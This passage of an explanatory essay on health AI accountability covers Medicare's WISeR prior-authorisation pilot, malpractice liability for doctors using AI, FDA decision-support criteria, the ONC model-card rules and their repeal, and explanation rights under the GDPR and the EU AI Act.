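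Each company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, up to 20% according to EFF. It loses that payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also pays less to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records EFF published in September 2026. If a procedure costs $5,000 and the share is 20%, the company earns $1,000 for a refusal, $900 after the largest quality reduction, or nothing if the patient wins on appeal. Appeals are therefore a much stronger check than quality scores, but only when patients file them.

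The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The chance of approval may therefore have depended on the state as well as the patient's condition.

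In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March, as described by Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*:

- Genzeon (New Jersey) had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three.
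- Zyter (Arizona) had sent no decision letters at all.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its refusals showed "patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written replies from the other two. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The best evidence of harm to patients concerns delay. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

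A short statement of which coverage criterion the patient failed to meet would have made an appeal possible. An audit is the obvious way to investigate Virtix's pattern of refusals. An interpretable model would not have fixed the blank letter or the missing portal.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

CMS's main defence is that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, using "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes this statement, which CMS published before the October release, and also reports CMS's claim that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. "Transparent" seems to describe the review procedures, not the software. EFF doubts that the reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

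One figure suggests that the reviewers do more than sign what the software proposes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), relying on a news report about the records, states that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they reviewed the other 38 of every 100 requests, approving 22 and refusing 16. The AI was not necessarily wrong about those 22, since a company could design its software to approve the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. The figures also don't show whether the 16 refusals were correct.

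A reviewer who checks the patient's records against Medicare's criteria doesn't need to follow the software's calculation. But a reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may defer to it because of automation bias, and the reviewer's employer earns money from refusals. There are similar doubts about private Medicare insurers. Ziegler (2026), in the Columbia Law Review, discusses a Minnesota lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth Group used AI "in place of real medical professionals". A clinician's name on a refusal identifies someone formally responsible for it, but doesn't establish that this person made the decision. Records of review times and reversals would help to establish whether they did.

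### A doctor who cannot check the model

The treating doctor usually makes the final decision, and so is an obvious person to sue. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, explain how American malpractice law treats that doctor. Suppose standard care for a patient with pneumonia is admission to hospital, and a black-box model recommends sending the patient home. A doctor who admits the patient will probably be safe from a lawsuit, even if the model was right. A doctor who follows the model has departed from standard care and may be liable if the patient dies. The safest course for the doctor is therefore to use the model only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes most of its value.

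Overruling a model can be risky too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge hypothetical cases. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected the advice. Participants read short descriptions and did not hear evidence as a jury would, but a doctor could reasonably worry about an ignored alert in the patient's record.

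An interpretable model helps most when the doctor wants to overrule it, because the doctor can record which input was wrong, such as a mistaken seizure history in 2HELPS2B, and what the corrected risk is. For a doctor who follows the model, good test results may be a better defence than a readable formula. For example, a radiologist who used mammography software as the MASAI trial did could cite that trial.

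In late 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a brief on how to share this burden. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief argues doctors, AI developers and the organisations that use clinical AI each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. In the AMA's view, doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against a faulty tool when much of its development and use is outside their control. The article's headline goes too far, because an AMA brief can't make a company liable, which is for courts and legislatures to decide. The AMA also has an obvious interest in protecting its members. But dividing responsibility among these groups is sensible if responsibility depends on who could have found the error. The developer may be the only one who knows that most of the training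 records were unusable. The hospital chooses the threshold for alerts, and the doctor is best placed to notice that a fact about the patient is wrong.

### Reasons that people make up afterwards

Critics of the accountability argument reply that the reasons people give for their decisions are often no better than post hoc explanations. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues' observation that people are frequently mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A nurse in Arkansas might have settled on 40 hours from a general impression and then listed needs that added up to 40. It seems unfair to demand better explanations from software than from the nurse.

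Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. Appeals are mostly about justification. If Medicare refuses the injection because the patient tried only four weeks of other treatment, and the patient proves it was six, the refusal should be overturned regardless of when the reviewer thought of that reason. The reason is useful because it commits Medicare to reversing the refusal if the reason is false and to applying the same rule to the next patient.

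How a decision was made matters more when someone suspects a hidden motive. A company paid for savings could pick out the most expensive requests and then look for a criterion each one fails. Every refusal letter might give a true reason, and a patient who appealed would lose. Comparing refusal rates for cheap and expensive requests of similar merit could expose the practice, and so could reading the screening model, if cost were one of its inputs.

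The other objection is that an interpretable model can shift blame onto the clinician. If the formula was on the screen, a hospital or software company can say that the doctor could have checked it and should have noticed the mistake. The experiments on apartment prices suggest that this would often be unfair, since people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors. An assessor in Idaho with the full list of amounts could have traced every dollar of a budget without being able to tell that the state had discarded most of its data.

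Keeping the formula secret wouldn't protect clinicians, who may also be sued for following a black box. It would be fairer to hold them responsible only for errors they had the time, training and authority to find and correct. Contracts between hospitals and software companies could state who must check the data, the target and the threshold, so that nobody can later assign those duties to whoever was on the ward.

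## What United States and European rules require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that health prediction models must be interpretable. Instead, depending on the rule, a doctor must be able to check the basis for a recommendation, a developer must disclose facts about the model, or the person affected must get an explanation. A black-box model can meet most of these requirements, though some of them limit how much its owner can keep secret.

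| Rule | What it demands | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical decision support | A basis that a health professional can check, or else regulation as a medical device | In force |
| US certification of health-record software (HTI-1) | 31 facts about each predictive tool | In force until December 28 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An explanation for people subject to automated decisions | In force |
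| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for use and human oversight | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for people affected by certain listed systems | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

### When software escapes FDA regulation

The FDA regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device is wide enough to include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria, all of which a program must meet:

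1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from equipment that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

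A program that fails one of these criteria is a device, and its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which may include getting permission to sell it. Those requirements don't include an interpretable model. Software that looks for cancer in mammograms, like the program in the MASAI trial, fails the first criterion however well its makers explain it, but it can still be sold. Companies whose software gives advice based on ordinary records can therefore choose between showing doctors the basis for a recommendation, as the fourth criterion requires, and accepting regulation.

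Whether software meets the first criterion can depend on how often it receives a measurement. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but treats a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The same short formula could therefore be exempt when it uses a single result but count as a device when it uses the stream.

### What the FDA wants doctors to see

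The FDA issued its current guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. To satisfy the fourth criterion, it recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the software and its intended users and patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
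- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

These are recommendations, and a company may meet the criterion another way. They apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Most of the list concerns disclosure. A company can describe its general method as "AI/ML techniques", and nothing on the list requires it to reveal a model's weights. The FDA comes closer to interpretability when it adds that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

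### Three programs tested against the criteria

One of the FDA's examples easily meets the agency's requirements. A program takes a patient's diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, laboratory results and demographic details, and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor can see which guideline the program used, how the patient's details match its criteria, and whether any expected information was missing. Such software is close to an interpretable model because a doctor with the guideline could produce the same list by hand.

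In the FDA's example of a failure, a program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The label states its purpose, users and patients, and doctors have plenty of time to decide. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because doctors can't tell which facts the program takes from the record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also have no details on whether the training and validation data were independent, or on matters such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density.

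The company could fix all of this without publishing the model's weights. It could disclose the inputs and the data and, if the model is a black box, use a post hoc method such as SHAP to list the influential variables. The guidance doesn't mention faithfulness, so a list that misdescribed the model might be enough. A proprietary machine-learning score can therefore probably qualify if its owner discloses the inputs, the data and the test results, but an owner who keeps the inputs secret will have trouble. In practice, the criterion is stricter about secrecy than about complexity. A court could read the statute more strictly, because a doctor who knows every input to a sum of several hundred decision trees has arguably not reviewed the basis for its output.

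A score may also fail the third criterion. The FDA reads "recommendations" to mean options for a professional to consider, so a program that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not meet the criterion. But the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the program if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance. This enforcement policy is less secure than an exemption because the FDA can change it without Congress.

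Software that calculates a simple score for an urgent decision counts as a device, even if anyone could work out the score on paper. In another of the FDA's examples, a radiologist scores the head scan of a patient who may be having a stroke, and software applies a scoring algorithm to decide whether the doctor should start a particular drug. The FDA classes this software as a device, partly because it directs a specific treatment and partly because the decision is urgent. The agency believes that professionals making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

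The same list of devices includes sepsis alerts. On this reading, both versions of Epic's sepsis model are devices when hospitals use them to trigger alerts, regardless of how easy the models are to understand.

Under this rule, the FDA counts only the time available at the bedside, so the developer of an urgent tool gains no regulatory advantage from making it interpretable. A reasonable objection is that a doctor can check a six-item score in seconds, and a hospital committee can study it months before anyone needs it. However, the apartment-price experiments give some support to the FDA's caution, because seeing a simple formula didn't help people catch its large errors.

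The seizure score 2HELPS2B would be hard to classify. Software that read the EEG itself would fail the first criterion. If a neurologist read the EEG and entered the findings, those findings would probably count as medical information, as a radiologist's written report does. It would then matter whether the FDA considered the choice between one hour and 24 hours of recording time-critical, which is hard to predict from its examples.

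### What the exemption leaves unchecked

If a program qualifies for the exemption, the FDA doesn't review it as a device. The mammogram program might qualify after filling its three gaps even if its published results were mediocre, because the agency would rely on doctors to read and judge those results. Experiments on explanations give little reason to expect doctors to do this well. It is also unclear what a checkable basis would be for software that writes its own reasons. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI covers this question, among others.

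Other health models are outside these rules or under different ones. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers can't use the exemption. A separate part of the Cures Act exempts administrative software for health-care facilities, including programs that predict future use of care from past claims. This would probably cover the algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs, although it had more influence on who received care than many devices do. An epidemic forecast isn't a medical device either, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

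### Thirty-one facts about each predictive tool

The main American disclosure rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified records, according to The National Law Review. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

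In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives the full list, which falls into nine groups:

| Subject | Attributes | Developer may mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 4 | 0 |
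| Known risks and uses to avoid | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to ensure fairness | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring after installation | 4 | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

None of the 31 items is the model's calculation, so a black-box model can comply in full. The 11 items that a developer may mark as unavailable include all those on external validation, performance on outside data and effects on patients' health. A company that had tested its model only on its own data could therefore comply by stating that it had no other results. A hospital could still treat the missing results as a warning.

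The rule also doesn't require developers to list every input. They must at least disclose whether the model uses any of nine kinds of information: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and assessments of health status. They would not have to disclose that a model uses information about antibiotics.

One attribute, a description of the value the tool produces, would probably have exposed the fault in the care-management algorithm but not the one in Epic's first sepsis model. An honest entry for the algorithm would have been "predicted cost", and a hospital that wanted to measure need might have decided not to use it. The entry for the sepsis model could have been "risk of sepsis", without mentioning billing codes or inputs that reflected doctors' own suspicions.

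HTI-1 also required developers to analyse each tool for possible harm related to eight characteristics, including "intelligibility", and to take steps to reduce the risks they found. This was the closest the rule came to requiring interpretability, but a developer could comply by recording that a model was hard to understand and training its users.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* applies the duty to any predictive tool that a health record company offers as part of its certified product, even if another company built it. A company that supplies no tools doesn't have to provide the contents of the label, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). A hospital that builds its own model therefore gets empty fields to fill in. The software has to make the label's information available to a limited set of users whom the hospital identifies,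 so patients and outside researchers have no right to see it.

### Why the agency is removing the label

On October 26, 2026, ONC released a rule, HTI-5, that ends the disclosure requirement for predictive tools and the duties to keep the information up to date and manage risks. The rule also removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors.

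According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the labels (often called model cards) during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The health department expects the whole of HTI-5, not just this change, to save $1.55 billion.

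A large majority of commenters opposed removing the label. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal bias or error. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the loss of rules that require "clarity about how AI tools used in healthcare were developed and tested", according to HealthLeaders. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents specialists in health data and clinical software, also objected. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for keeping the disclosures as part of continuous monitoring.

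The point about busy clinicians is probably true, but it is a weak reason for removing the label, because a label that nurses rarely open may still help a hospital's purchasing committee. Some commenters replied that the label's real readers are the people who choose, buy and monitor software for a hospital. The text of HTI-1 supports them. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes a duty to display the information to clinicians at the point of care, but HTI-1 required only that a limited set of identified users could access it.

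ONC has a stronger case when it argues that the benefit is unproven. The requirement will have lasted less than two years, and its defenders haven't produced evidence that it improved patients' care. The spread of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that a label helps only if someone at the hospital reads it and has the authority to refuse the tool.

The agency did drop its plan to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the rule. Health-care providers had argued that without the criteria they would have to check for these features themselves, and that small and rural providers had too little bargaining power to demand them in contracts. The same argument applies to model cards. A rural hospital with one or two IT staff may not be able to insist, as a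 large university hospital can, on seeing validation results before it signs a contract.

The federal rules that ONC points to leave gaps. Many of the tools built into health records are outside the FDA's device review. The discrimination rule requires providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals could get much of that information from the label, but from late December they will have to ask the developer, and the certification programme does not require the developer to answer.

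Developers who rely on the FDA's decision-support exemption will still have to tell doctors about the inputs, the data and the validation results, which overlap heavily with the 31 attributes. But the FDA doesn't routinely check tools that their makers consider exempt, whereas a certification body had to check the record software. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again after every update.

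### The right to an explanation in European law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, didn't give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

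According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible for an automated decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person affected can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it.

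Suppose a public insurer automatically refuses a patient home nursing because their score is 58 and the cut-off is 60. The insurer might satisfy the Court by explaining that it used the patient's age, diagnoses and mobility assessment, and that a recorded need for help with stairs would have added five points. Publishing the formula would not be enough. With the explanation, the patient could see that the assessor had forgotten to record this need and that correcting the mistake would raise the score to 63.

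The insurer could produce the same explanation for a black box by changing one answer and running the model again. But if several changes might reverse the refusal, the insurer could choose to report one that doesn't help the patient, such as being ten years older. It is also uncertain whether a general description of a large neural network would count as the principles actually applied. A simplified imitation of the network, like the formulas that LIME produces, might describe principles that the network never used. An interpretable model would make compliance easier, though its owner would still have to explain it in plain language.

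In the European Union, an organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the organisation's interests against those of the person requesting it and decides how much to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that a member country may not have a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under this approach, Idaho could not simply have refused to reveal its Medicaid formula.

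The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it doesn't normally cover a doctor who considers a risk score and then decides. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A hospital that always followed a score might therefore be covered even if a doctor signed each decision. In a programme like WISeR, where clinicians review refusals, coverage would depend largely on how often they disagreed with the software. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions based on health data, mainly to cases where the person has explicitly consented or the law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest.

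### Which health systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. A health AI system can be in this class because it is part of a regulated product or because the Act lists its use as high-risk. The regulated products include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and European device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services such as health care, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls or emergency patients.

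| Use | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms or suggesting a diagnosis | Yes | No |
| Deciding eligibility for publicly funded care | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting emergency calls or patients | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting influenza admissions for a region | No | No |

A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a file for a human decision. The developer cannot make this argument if the system profiles individuals, as most models of personal health risk do.

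Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In practice, this mostly means providing instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight and, where applicable, any technical features that help to explain its output. "Where applicable" is open to broad interpretation, and the article doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the calculation. A well-documented black box can therefore comply, provided its owner discloses its accuracy. The information goes to the hospital or agency, not to patients.

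Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. These are sensible aims, but experiments on explanations suggest that they are difficult to achieve. A company might try to meet the requirement about automation bias with just a warning on the screen. The article doesn't require proof that supervisors catch the system's errors.

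Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully. Unlike the GDPR right, this covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. But it may require less detail, because explaining a system's role in a decision is easier than explaining its logic. An agency could perhaps comply by stating that a black box put the applicant in a low-need group, that an official reviewed the file, and that the official refused care because the applicant could dress and wash without help.

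Article 86 applies only to listed uses. It could cover a patient refused publicly funded home care, but not a woman whose radiologist missed her cancer while using AI, unless that system also fell under a listed use. Her doctor may still owe her an explanation under national medical law.

The simplest formulas may not be covered by the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes those based only on rules that people wrote. Stanford's vaccine formula and the Arkansas home-care algorithm probably would not have been covered, although both caused serious problems. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

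### When the AI Act's requirements apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A European hospital buying diagnostic software in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help patients much before December 2027.

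Under the Act's transitional provisions, the rules generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A hospital could keep using an older black-box system for years without the documentation that a new one would need.

How the AI Act applies to medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to them directly. The EU would then have to write similar requirements into its device rules, which would also set the timetable for diagnostic software.
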